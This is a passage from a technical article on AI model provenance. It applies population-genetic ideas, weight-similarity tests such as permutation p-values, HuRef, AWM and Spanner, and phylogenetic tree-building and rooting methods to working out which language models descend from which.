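A copied checkpoint comes from a single file, not an ancestral population, and is identical to the original when it is made. There is no earlier variation to subtract and no extra wait for a common ancestor, so the weights split exactly when the models do. This conclusion rests on the definitions of a copy and a checkpoint, not on an experiment, but it is hard to see how it could fail for a plain copy.

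For the same reason, incomplete lineage sorting can't happen to a copied checkpoint. If some layers of a suspect model seem to come from one model and some from another, an investigator needs a different explanation, such as merging.

The coalescent also assumes that any two lineages eventually have a common ancestor, which an investigator of models shouldn't assume. In Nordborg's description, lineages traced backwards merge but never end, whereas a model's lineage ends at a random initialization. Two models trained separately from scratch therefore have no common ancestor in their weights. Applying the coalescent to two models would assume the relationship that the investigator is trying to test.

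Even within one family, some models have many direct children and others have none. Unequal numbers of children don't by themselves rule out using the coalescent. Nordborg explains that if the number of offspring has a variance of $\sigma^2$, lineages often merge as in the standard model, but $\sigma^2$ times faster. This assumes that the number of offspring is unrelated to inherited traits, but developers presumably prefer to build on models that work well.

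A brief search found no study that uses the coalescent to infer or date the ancestry of AI models. The nearest uses in machine learning are in *Bayesian Agglomerative Clustering with Coalescents* (2009), which uses Kingman's coalescent to group data into trees, including data on the world's languages, and *Bayesian Multitask Learning with Latent Hierarchies* (2014), which uses it to arrange related learning tasks in a hierarchy. Neither paper's trees represent one model descending from another.

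### Unreleased common ancestors

Copying removes the biological gap between gene splits and population splits, but the date of a split can still differ from the dates outsiders know. Suppose a lab finishes a base model in April and never releases it. The lab fine-tunes one copy into a chat model and another into a coding model, then releases the chat model in June and the coding model in September. The weights of the two public models split in April. An outsider who used June as the date of the split would divide the changes by too short a period and overestimate the rate, much as biologists do when they assign a fossil's age to the wrong split.

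This could also lead to a false accusation. Say another company downloads the chat model in July and builds a product from it. An investigator who compares the product only with the coding model would find that the two split in April, at a checkpoint that nobody outside the lab should have had. That would look like a theft or leak, even though the company started from public weights. Comparing the product with the chat model as well would remove the suspicion.

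Again, this follows from the definitions, whatever test is used. Biologists can estimate the extra wait from the size of the ancestral population. There is no similar formula for a lab's unreleased checkpoints, since the lab decides when to branch and publish a model. An investigator would need the lab's records.

### Drift in models trained on other models' outputs

Coalescent reasoning fits outputs better than weights, because training on a model's outputs involves random sampling. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) represents what a model knows as a list of items, such as facts, skills or behaviors, each with a probability. To produce a child, a program draws $n$ items at random from the parent and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in that sample. This is the Wright-Fisher model, except that the population is the $n$ training examples rather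 than a group of models.

Gilestro measures diversity, $H$, as the chance that two random items from the same model differ. With no new data from outside, its expected value after $t$ generations is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

We can derive this by tracing items back through the generations. Two items drawn from the child come from the same training example with probability $1/n$, in which case they are identical. Otherwise, they go back to two independent draws from the parent. The factor $(1 - 1/n)^t$ is therefore the chance that two lineages haven't merged within $t$ generations, as in the coalescent with $n$ in place of $N$. With 200 training examples per generation, diversity halves in about 138 generations.

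Others have found the same process in simple models of text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a model of word frequencies, repeatedly refitted to its own output, follows Wright-Fisher drift. On average a word's frequency doesn't change, but a rare word can be missing from one sample by chance and is then lost for good. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that common words are lost slowly. A word that occurs 100 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

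In principle, the loss of diversity could serve as a clock that counts generations of training on outputs, but it would have the usual problem that rate and time are hard to separate. A 10% loss could mean 21 generations with 200 examples each or 211 generations with 2,000. Most disputes about distillation also involve a single generation and a large sample. Under Gilestro's formula, a student trained on 100,000 outputs would lose about 0.001% of its teacher's diversity, which is surely too little to detect. A real student also often starts from an existing model, so it contains information that was never in the sample.

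Real networks also depart from the formula in both directions. Gilestro found that networks generating sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A network that drew handwritten digits lost diversity faster because it favored its most common outputs. When Gilestro trained a fresh copy on each generation's drawings, the number of kinds of digit fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations. Adding one adjustable parameter to the copying step reproduces either bias, but anyone using the clock would have to measure that parameter for each kind of network.

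The clock can also saturate. If each generation's training data includes some real examples, diversity falls only until those examples add as much as is lost. Gilestro calculates that ten real examples per generation are enough to hold diversity at about 95% of the real data's level, no matter how many of the parent's outputs are also included. Once diversity levels off, a lineage looks much the same after 1,000 generations as after 10,000.

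Finally, the formula assumes that nobody chooses which outputs to train on. But developers often keep only answers that pass a test or that a reviewer likes, and Riis treats this filtering as selection rather than drift. Filtering can remove an item in one generation or preserve it indefinitely, so the loss of diversity would depend on the filter as well as the number of generations.

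## Can the weights of two models show that they share an ancestor?

Biologists have to line up two genes before counting the differences between them. If one species has lost a single letter near the start of a gene, every later letter shifts one place to the left, and a position-by-position comparison would make two nearly identical genes look unrelated. Comparing the weights of two models poses a similar problem, because very different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs.

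### Different weights, same model

A language model is a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Llama 3.1-8B. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In Llama and many similar models, the MLP calculates

$$\text{MLP}(x) = O\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model, and $G$, $U$ and $O$ are weight matrices. $\sigma$ applies a fixed function to each number in a list, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Row $i$ of $G$, row $i$ of $U$ and column $i$ of $O$ together make up neuron $i$. The output is a sum over the neurons, so swapping two neurons in all three matrices doesn't change it. Each MLP in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which could be in any order.

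Doubling a neuron's row in $U$ and halving its column in $O$ also leaves the output unchanged. So does rotating the model's internal coordinates. Llama 3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If every matrix that writes these numbers rotates them in the same way, and every matrix that reads them undoes the rotation, the answers stay the same even though almost every weight is different. (The scaling steps between the matrices need a small adjustment too.)

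Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts neurons in place, without shuffling or rotating the weights, so neuron 57 of a fine-tuned model is a modified version of neuron 57 of its parent. An investigator has to search for the corresponding weights only if somebody has pruned, enlarged or disguised the model.

### How similar unrelated weights look

A common measure of similarity between two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

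$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical lists and 0 for orthogonal lists, which are at right angles. If $a$ and $b$ contain independent random numbers centred on zero, the products $a_i b_i$ are positive about as often as they are negative, so they nearly cancel. For lists of $n$ numbers, the cosine is then typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.016 for one neuron's 4,096 weights in $U$ and about 0.0001 for the whole matrix.

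Two unrelated DNA sequences match at about a quarter of their sites, whereas two sets of random weights have almost no correlation. So even a faint resemblance between two weight matrices needs an explanation.

Matching weights are evidence of common ancestry because separately trained models are unlikely to converge on the same weights, although it is conceivable. Ordinary training doesn't determine which neuron learns which function, so neuron 12 in one model may do what neuron 9,000 does in another, and the two models may use different internal coordinates.

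Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models with the same architecture, data and method, but different random initial weights and data order. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Their two main tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, so the shared data did not make the models look related. Eighteen billion tokens is a short training run by current standards, but the same tests also found no relation between fully trained models such as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA.

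### A p-value from shuffled neurons

The test by Zhu and colleagues uses the arbitrary order of the neurons to calculate a p-value. The neurons in a layer all start with weights drawn from the same random distribution, and standard training methods treat them alike whatever their position. Shuffling model A's neurons before training would therefore have produced the same trained model with its neurons shuffled. Every ordering of A was equally likely, so the shuffled versions are "exchangeable" with the real one. If model B is independent of A, it should resemble the real A no more than it resembles a shuffled copy.

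The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's neurons at random $T$ times and measure how similar each copy is to B.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is $(1+k)/(T+1)$.

With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The p-value is exact, so an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of producing 0.01, whatever their training data. The proof requires A's initialization and training to treat neurons alike, but it assumes nothing about B. A's developer can therefore rely on a small p-value without trusting anything B's developer claims.

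Shuffling also makes it possible to use a crude measure of similarity, the plain distance between two models' weights. Earlier researchers had found that this distance is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones, perhaps because some models have larger weights or have trained for longer. When Zhu and colleagues used the distance in their shuffling test, every related pair they tried had a p-value of 0.01. The shuffled copies show how large the distance should be for each pair if the models are unrelated.

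Getting much smaller p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so they also devised a faster statistic. A program calculates the cosine between every neuron of A and every neuron of B in the same layer, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For unrelated models, this pairing is a random permutation. For related ones, neuron 1 should mostly pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. The test measures this with Spearman's rank correlation,

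$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi_i - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of neurons and $\pi_i$ is the partner of neuron $i$. Suppose there are five neurons and the pairing is 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Then $r$ is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible pairings are at least this orderly, so the p-value is about 0.04. With 14,336 neurons, even a correlation of 0.1 would be 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated models.

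This statistic depends on whether each neuron's best match is in the right place, even if the match is quite poor. That is probably why it still works after long fine-tuning. It easily detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, despite Llemma's 750 billion extra training tokens.

The neurons in each block can be shuffled separately, so each block gives an independent p-value. Fisher's method combines them by adding up $-2\ln p$ over all the blocks and comparing the total with its known distribution for unrelated models. If 32 blocks each gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

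Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer's number format, which stops at about $10^{-308}$. The p-values for the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test could also tell apart models with similar names. Compared with Llama 2, its fine-tune Vicuna 1.5 had a p-value too small to represent, while Vicuna 1.1, which descends from the first Llama, had a p-value of 0.16.

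Among larger models, the test linked Miqu-70B, which had leaked from the company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B. It found no link between Llama 2-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture (p = 0.54).

### When the neurons may be out of order

If B's developer reorders the neurons after fine-tuning, the test loses its power, because neuron 57 of A no longer corresponds to neuron 57 of B. The test also can't compare models with different numbers of neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version with weaker assumptions.

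The second version relies on every neuron having a row in both $G$ and $U$. The investigator runs sample text through both models and records the values of $Gx$ and $Ux$ for every neuron. A program pairs the neurons of A and B using only the $G$ values, then pairs them again using only the $U$ values. If B descends from A, both pairings should match each neuron in A with its descendant in B, even if the descendant has moved to a different position. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should be independent. This version computes the rank correlation between the two pairings.

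This version has no proof. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reorder the rows of $G$ and keep the outputs unchanged unless they reorder $U$ in the same way. Unrelated models might also develop neurons that resemble each other in both $G$ and $U$, which would be convergence.

The evidence against this problem is good but incomplete. For the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. For the two models that differed only in initialization and data order, the results were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on. Four random numbers appear in descending order one time in 24, so this may well be luck, and the results from the fully trained models suggest that it is. Continuing that training run would still be a useful check.

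Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat this version by replacing single MLPs. In a fine-tune of Llama 2, they swapped one MLP for a randomly initialized one of twice the width and trained the new MLP to imitate the old one. They repeated this for each of the 32 MLPs. The test still matched every replacement to Llama 2, with values below $10^{-170}$ for 31 of them and about $10^{-26}$ for the other, whose training had mostly failed.

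This result suggests that a copied model is hard to disguise, but it also makes a match harder to interpret. The new MLP contained none of the old one's weights, so imitating a layer closely enough seems to recreate its neurons. A low value for a single layer is therefore not quite proof that somebody copied that layer's weights. Ordinary distillation shouldn't have the same effect, since a student learns from the teacher's final outputs and not from the inputs and outputs of each layer.

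The second version can also compare any block of one model with any block of another. Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B, has 28 blocks instead of 32 and 8,192 neurons per MLP instead of 14,336. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of blocks and counted values below $10^{-4}$ as matches. Each of the small model's 28 blocks matched one block of the large model, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the large model had no match, so Meta presumably removed them. In the first block, the surviving neurons came from all over the original MLP, not just its first 8,192.

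The test was less successful with the even smaller Llama 3.2-1B, where it matched only 13 of the 16 blocks. This model also came from Llama 3.1-8B, so the test probably missed the other three matches. A block without a match may have changed too much for the test to recognize it.

### What a similarity score means

The p-values don't show how closely two models are related. Vicuna 1.5 and Llemma both reach the floor of $10^{-308}$ when compared with Llama 2, although Llemma had far more extra training. Ranking relatives by closeness requires a distance or a similarity score, which has to be compared with the scores of unrelated models. A similarity score of 80% is strong evidence of shared ancestry if unrelated models score 1%, but very weak evidence if they often score 90%.

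HuRef, a method from 2024, calculates its score from products of weight matrices that stay the same when the model's internal coordinates are rotated, even though the matrices themselves change. One of these products is $E W_Q^\top W_K E^\top$, where $E$ holds the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input) and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two of the attention matrices. However, Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who copied a model could disguise it from HuRef by also altering the scaling steps between the matrices. Disguised this way, an exact copy of Llama 2 scored about the same as an unrelated model.

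HuRef can also fail to detect shared ancestry after long further training. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, tested it on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. The HuRef score for the two models was only about half a standard deviation from the average for unrelated models.

Their own method, AWM, aligns the models before comparing them. It uses the embeddings of tokens that both models have to find which internal coordinates correspond, including any whose signs are reversed. It then puts one model's coordinates in the other's order, compares $W_Q$ and $W_K$ layer by layer, and averages the results. The comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores any remaining rotations. For each model, CKA makes a table of how similar each row of a matrix is to every other row, then measures how well the two tables agree.

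Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 90 unrelated pairs of models and 60 related pairs, including pruned models and models with long further training. Unrelated pairs had an average similarity of 0.49% for 7B models and 0.26% for 13B models, with a maximum of 1.5%. Most fine-tunes scored above 99%. The related pair that was hardest to identify, Llama 3.2-1B and its 8B parent, scored 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average, which works out to a similarity of just under 4%.

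AWM therefore separated the two groups perfectly, but the gap was much narrower for that pair than for a typical fine-tune. Even if the 90 pairs were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. They are less informative than that because they come from only 20 sets of weights. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that researchers have mostly tested such methods on fine-tuned models, where detection is "considerably easier".

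Other scores can be high for unrelated models. REEF, for instance, applies CKA to activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing sample text. Zeng and colleagues found that REEF gave the unrelated models Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA a similarity score of 95%. AWM's score for the same pair was 0.7%.

A known bias in ordinary CKA is part of the trouble. If each of $n$ sample texts gives a list of $d$ activations and $d$ is much larger than $n$, the lists within each model are all nearly at right angles to one another. The two models' similarity tables then look alike, even if the activations are random. For random activations, CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.976 with 200 samples and 8,192 activations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gives the same value for a comparison of that size. AWM uses a corrected formula that removes the bias. The bias can't fully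 explain REEF's results, though, since some unrelated pairs scored as low as 5%.

Similar behaviour can also raise a score based on activations. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of groups of neurons that become active together in two models given the same text. The score is high for Qwen models of different sizes, such as 3B and 7B. A high score therefore helps to recognize a model family, but it is weak evidence that one model's weights descend from the other's, because developers usually train each size from its own random weights.

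Simple statistics of the weights can be ambiguous evidence of shared ancestry. One method compares the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer. These values stay fairly stable during further training, but a few dozen numbers are a coarse summary of billions of weights, and two developers who use similar training recipes might well end up with similar values.

### The Spanner distance

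AWM uses shared tokens only to line up the two models' coordinates. The Spanner distance, $D$, describes every layer in terms of tokens that all the models share. Ritch calculates it in four stages.

The first stage handles the norms, which are steps that multiply each internal coordinate by a learned number before the next matrix is applied. Doubling that number and halving the corresponding weights in the next matrix leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Spanner therefore multiplies each scaling number into the neighbouring matrix ("folding" the norm), so that only their product matters.

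Next, Spanner combines each layer's matrices into products that stay the same when somebody reorders or rescales the neurons. For an MLP, one of these is

$$F = \sum_j u_j o_j^\top$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$ from $U$ and $o_j$ holds its outgoing weights from $O$. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum, and doubling $u_j$ while halving $o_j$ leaves each term as it was. Spanner uses two other products for each MLP and two for each attention part.

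The third stage removes rotations and differences in size. Let $E$ contain the input embeddings of the shared tokens, and let $V$ contain the lists of numbers that the model uses to turn its final internal state into probabilities for those tokens. Spanner calculates $EFV^\top$, a table with a row and a column for each shared token. A rotation $R$ of the internal coordinates turns $E$ into $ER$, $V$ into $VR$ and $F$ into $R^\top F R$, so the table becomes

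$$(ER)(R^\top F R)(VR)^\top = E F V^\top$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. The table's size depends only on the number of shared tokens, so a 1B model and an 8B model have tables of the same size. In Ritch's main experiments there were 24,554 shared tokens, which would mean about 600 million entries per table. Spanner therefore compresses each table to 16,384 numbers using a random projection that roughly preserves angles.

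Finally, Spanner compares the models as wholes. Each layer is now a single long list of numbers, which we can think of as a direction in a space with a great many dimensions. Together, a model's layers span a subspace, and $D$ is the angle between the two models' subspaces:

$$\cos D = \frac{\text{overlap of the two subspaces}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers of dimensions in the two subspaces. If the subspaces share some dimensions exactly and the rest are at right angles, the overlap is the number they share. For example, removing 4 of a model's 28 layers leaves 24 in common, so $\cos D = 24/\sqrt{24 \times 28} = 0.926$ and $D$ should be 0.3876 radians, which is the value Ritch measured. Duplicating layers or disguising a model with any of the rearrangements that Spanner should ignore gave distances below 0.00001.

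The table gives Ritch's median distances for several kinds of relationship. A right angle is 1.571.

| Relationship | Number of pairs | Median $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and parent | 59 | 0.141 |
| Pruned to fewer neurons and coordinates | 3 | 1.056 |
| Long further training on new data | 9 | 1.441 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 2 | 1.565 |
| Unrelated, from different labs | 2,625 | 1.568 |

### How well the scores detect relatives

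Ritch tested Spanner on the pairs that Zeng and colleagues had assembled. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair looks closer than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The last column of the table gives the number of related pairs found when at most 1% of unrelated pairs may be wrongly counted as related. With 90 pairs, this limit allows no such errors.

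| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs found (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Aligned attention weights | 1.000 | 60 |
| Spanner | Subspaces of weight products | 0.991 | 58 |
| HuRef | Weight products | 0.957 | 52 |
| Spread of attention weights | Standard deviations | 0.957 | 45 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.778 | 18 |

HuRef and the spread of attention weights have the same AUROC, but HuRef finds seven more relatives when no false positives are allowed. The last column therefore matters more to someone who might accuse a company of copying.

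One of Spanner's two misses is probably a labelling error. The benchmark's documentation lists a 1.5B Nemotron model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's page names a different parent. AWM's code uses another model in its place, so AWM's perfect score doesn't depend on this pair.

Spanner's other miss is a real error, in which it puts Llama 3.2-1B at a distance of 1.565 from its 8B parent, almost a right angle. Meta made the 1B model by pruning the 8B model heavily and then training the result for a long time by distillation. Spanner sums over all the neurons in a layer, so removing many of them and retraining the rest can change the sums almost completely. Matching neurons one by one works better here, because the surviving neurons can still be recognizable.

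Ritch assembled a separate set of 117 models with 83 documented parent-child pairs. When only models from different labs counted as unrelated, the AUROC was 0.9994 and Spanner missed only that same Llama pair at the 1% false positive level. When undocumented pairs from the same lab also counted as unrelated, the AUROC was 0.9955 and Spanner found 78 of the 83 pairs. Some of the apparent false positives in this second test could be relatives that nobody has documented. If they aren't, a 1% rate would mean more than 60 false matches among about 6,400 unrelated pairs.

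Distances close to a right angle are hard to interpret. Compressing the tables makes unrelated models appear to overlap slightly, which typically lowers $D$ by about 0.0007. Small overlaps also occur without compression. The uncompressed distance between a Gemma model from Google and a Llama model from Meta was 1.565, the same as between Llama 3.2-1B and its real parent. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, which have no documented weight descent between them, were slightly closer, at 1.561. A distance of 1.565 is therefore not evidence of a distant relationship.

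Spanner's main advantage over AWM is speed. It compresses each model once and can then compare any two in milliseconds. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 8B models with one another would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting downloads, while AWM would take 86 days and cost about $3,700. An investigator who didn't know a suspect model's parent could use Spanner to search for candidates, then calculate p-values for the closest few. The search could still miss a heavily pruned child such as Llama 3.2-1B.

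## Can the family tree and the direction of descent be recovered?

Distances between weights show which models are close relatives. Drawing a family tree also requires knowing where the lineages branched and which end of each branch is older. Biologists have good methods for finding the branching. Finding the direction is harder, because the distance between two models is the same whichever came first.

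### Building a tree from distances

Suppose a lab fine-tunes a base model into two intermediate models. It then makes two more models from each of these, A and B from one and C and D from the other, and releases only those four. An investigator measures the distances between them, in arbitrary units:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
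| D | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

It's tempting to start by pairing the two closest models, A and C, but they aren't siblings. B is A's sibling, and it looks distant only because the lab trained it for much longer. Neighbor joining, a method that Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, allows for this by considering how far each model is from all the others. For $n$ models, it calculates

$$Q_{ij} = (n-2)\,d_{ij} - r_i - r_j$$

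where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$, and $r_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s distances to all the rest. These sums are 15 for A, 25 for B, 15 for C and 19 for D. For A and B, $Q$ is $2 \times 7 - 15 - 25 = -26$, while for A and C it is $2 \times 3 - 15 - 15 = -24$. C and D also get $-26$, and every other pair gets $-24$. The method joins a pair with the lowest value, so it can start with A and B.

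It connects them at a new branching point, $u$. The length of A's branch is

$$\frac{d_{AB}}{2} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{2(n-2)} = 3.5 - 2.5 = 1$$

which leaves 6 for B's. The distance from $u$ to C is $(3 + 8 - 7)/2 = 2$, and the distance from $u$ to D is $(5 + 10 - 7)/2 = 4$. The program then replaces A and B with $u$ and repeats the process. It finds that C and D have branches of length 1 and 3, which meet at a point $v$, one unit from $u$. The finished tree reproduces the whole table. For example, the path from B to D has length $6 + 1 + 3 = 10$.

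Real distances never fit a tree this well, but neighbor joining still finds the right branching if every distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest branch. It also works even when the lineages have changed at different rates, as in the example, where B's branch is six times as long as A's.

The method does need distances that add up along the branches, so Ritch builds trees from $D^2$, the square of the Spanner distance. $D$ is an angle, and if two successive small changes to a model are at right angles, the squares of their distances roughly add, by Pythagoras' theorem. Changes of 0.3 and 0.4 then make a distance of about 0.5, not 0.7.

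### How well this works for models

Ritch tried neighbor joining on the 117 documented models from the Spanner tests, which belong to 34 lineages. A family, meaning a model and all its documented descendants, counted as recovered if a single branch of the tree separated exactly those models from the rest. This test is demanding because a family fails it if even one descendant is misplaced. Neighbor joining recovered 35 of the 49 families. NeighborNet, a related method that can draw networks as well as trees, recovered 40, though the difference could be due to chance.

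Another check is whether the distances fit any tree at all. There are three ways to split four models into two pairs. In the example, the distances within the pairs add up to 11 for AB and CD, 13 for AC and BD, and 13 for AD and BC. When distances fit a tree perfectly, the two largest sums are equal. The four-point score $\delta$ divides the gap between the two largest sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest, so it is 0 for a perfect fit and at most 1.

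The average $\delta$ was 0.032 for models from the same lineage and 0.266 for models drawn from all the lineages. The higher figure is expected because unrelated models are nearly at right angles to one another, so the three sums are almost equal and small errors determine the score. Neighbor joining will still connect unrelated models, because it always produces a single tree. Investigators should use a test of relatedness to separate the families before drawing any trees.

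Within a lineage, two models that descend from the same ancestor by independent changes should each be closer to the ancestor than to the other, but this was true in only 74.5% of Ritch's 165 cases. In the other cases, the two descendants may have changed in similar directions or share a more recent, undocumented ancestor. Some may also have changed so much that their distances, measured as angles, are close to 90 degrees and differ mainly by noise.

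### Where is the root?

The tree of A, B, C and D has five branches, and the base model could be on any of them. Moving it changes which models descended from which, but not the length of the path between any two of the four models. Most trees that biologists build from DNA have the same problem. *Minimum variance rooting of phylogenetic trees and implications for species tree reconstruction* (Mai, Sayyari and Mirarab, 2017) explains that the usual models of mutation are reversible in time, so they produce trees without a root.

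Unlike most biological ancestors, a base model can be in the dataset alongside its descendants. Neighbor joining should then place it at a branching point, on a branch of almost no length. But an intermediate model with several children would look the same, so this placement doesn't identify the root.

Biologists most often find the root with an outgroup, a relative that split off before all the others. They add it to the data, and the point where it joins the tree is the root. *Quintet Rooting* warns that a very distant outgroup may join the tree at any branch with equal probability. An unrelated model would be useless as an outgroup, since its weight vector is at about a right angle to that of every member of the family. The investigator needs a model that shares weights with the family but branched off earlier, such as an early checkpoint of the base model. Choosing one requires already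 knowing part of the history.

Midpoint rooting needs no outgroup. It puts the root halfway along the longest path in the tree. In the example, the longest path runs from B to D and is 10 units long, so the midpoint is 5 units from B, on B's own 6-unit branch. The rooted tree would wrongly show B splitting off first and A as more closely related to C and D than to B.

Midpoint rooting is only sure to be right if every model is equally far from the root, as under a strict molecular clock. Extra training on one model is enough to move the midpoint. A released base model also breaks this condition, because it stops changing while its descendants continue to change. Mai and colleagues propose choosing the root that makes the distances to the tips as equal as possible. This did better than midpoint rooting in their simulations, but it also relies on lineages changing at roughly similar rates.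 All the methods they tried made many errors.

Ritch used midpoint rooting to draw a tree of 231 models. Midpoint rooting relies on the assumption that models change at a steady rate, so the root is not evidence of which model came first, and using such a tree to show that the rate is steady would be circular.

### Statistics that training changes in one direction

*Assessing Uncertainty in the Rooting of the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogeny* mentions another clue to the root. If mutations from one DNA letter to another are more common than the reverse, the difference can show the direction of descent. Biologists rarely use this because it requires strong assumptions and has performed poorly on real data. Two methods for models similarly look for a number that can be calculated from one model's weights and that training usually changes in the same direction.

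Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use the number of outliers, meaning weights far larger or smaller than the rest. Their method, MoTHer, measures outliers with kurtosis, which for one layer is

$$\frac{\text{average of } (w-\mu)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (w-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

where $w$ is a weight and $\mu$ is the layer's average weight. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to outliers. A thousand weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 have a kurtosis of about 3, and adding a single weight of 10 raises it to about 11.

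Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task. For each possible parent and child, their method, MoTHer, measures the distance between the two models' weights and adds a penalty if the kurtosis changes in the wrong direction. It then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, including penalties, in which every model except the root has one parent. On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five family trees, it got 94% of the links right, including their direction. On a deeper tree with five generations, it got 79%.

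However, the user has to specify which kind of training produced each model. Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, five versions of an image generator, came from continued general training, so Horwitz and colleagues reversed the direction of the kurtosis rule. MoTHer then got all but one of the links right. If they had treated the later versions as ordinary fine-tunes, the rule would have given the wrong direction of descent. An investigator often won't know which setting to use. For example, the long further training that turned Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-Coder could plausibly count as either continued general training or fine-tuning.

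Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, use the overall size of the weights instead. If a model starts with weights $\theta_0$ and training moves them by $m$, the squared size becomes

$$\|\theta_0 + m\|^2 = \|\theta_0\|^2 + 2\,\theta_0 \cdot m + \|m\|^2$$

The starting weights are random and centred on zero, so the middle term should be small, and the total grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Yu and Wang prove that this distance keeps growing in a simplified model of a very wide network. Their rule is that the model with smaller weights is the parent. An earlier version of the rule measured the distance from a "fake" initialization, a new set of random numbers standing in for the real starting weights, and gave the same trend.

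The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by 1% of their size. Then $\|m\|^2$ is 0.01% of $\|\theta_0\|^2$, and the middle term can cancel it if the movement points slightly back towards zero (a cosine of $-0.005$ is enough). Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pushes them in this direction. The proof allows only weak weight decay.

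The rule picked the right parent for more than 95% of Stable Diffusion fine-tunes and 88.6% of Llama 2 fine-tunes, but only 58.0% of Llama 3 fine-tunes, barely better than chance. Yu and Wang also trained a neural network to judge the direction of descent, which raised the Llama 3 figure to 80.0%. But the same parent models appeared in its training and test data, so the network may partly have learned to recognize Llama 3.

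A copier could also distort either statistic by rescaling the neurons, which can change the size of the weights and the number of outliers without affecting the model's answers. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gets the direction of descent from the probabilities that models give to fine-tuning data, without using weights.

### Using a third relative as a witness

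*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models with a third member of the same family, called the witness. Different fine-tunes usually move a parent's weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so a parent and two of its children are arranged roughly like a town and two villages, with straight roads of equal length leaving the town at a right angle. From the town, the villages are 90° apart, but from either village, the town and the other village are only 45° apart.

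Let $u_i$ be the change from the parent to child $i$, and $u_j$ the change from the parent to its sibling $j$, which serves as the witness. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and let $\lambda = \|u_i\|/\|u_j\|$ be their relative size. The parent's score is the cosine of the angle between the directions to the two children, which is simply $\rho$. From child $i$, the direction to the parent is $-u_i$ and the direction to the sibling is $u_j - u_i$, so the child's score is

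$$\frac{\|u_i\|^2 - u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j - u_i\|} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

The test labels the model with the lower score as the parent. Li and colleagues prove that this label is correct exactly when $\rho < \lambda/2$, as long as the two changes aren't along the same line.

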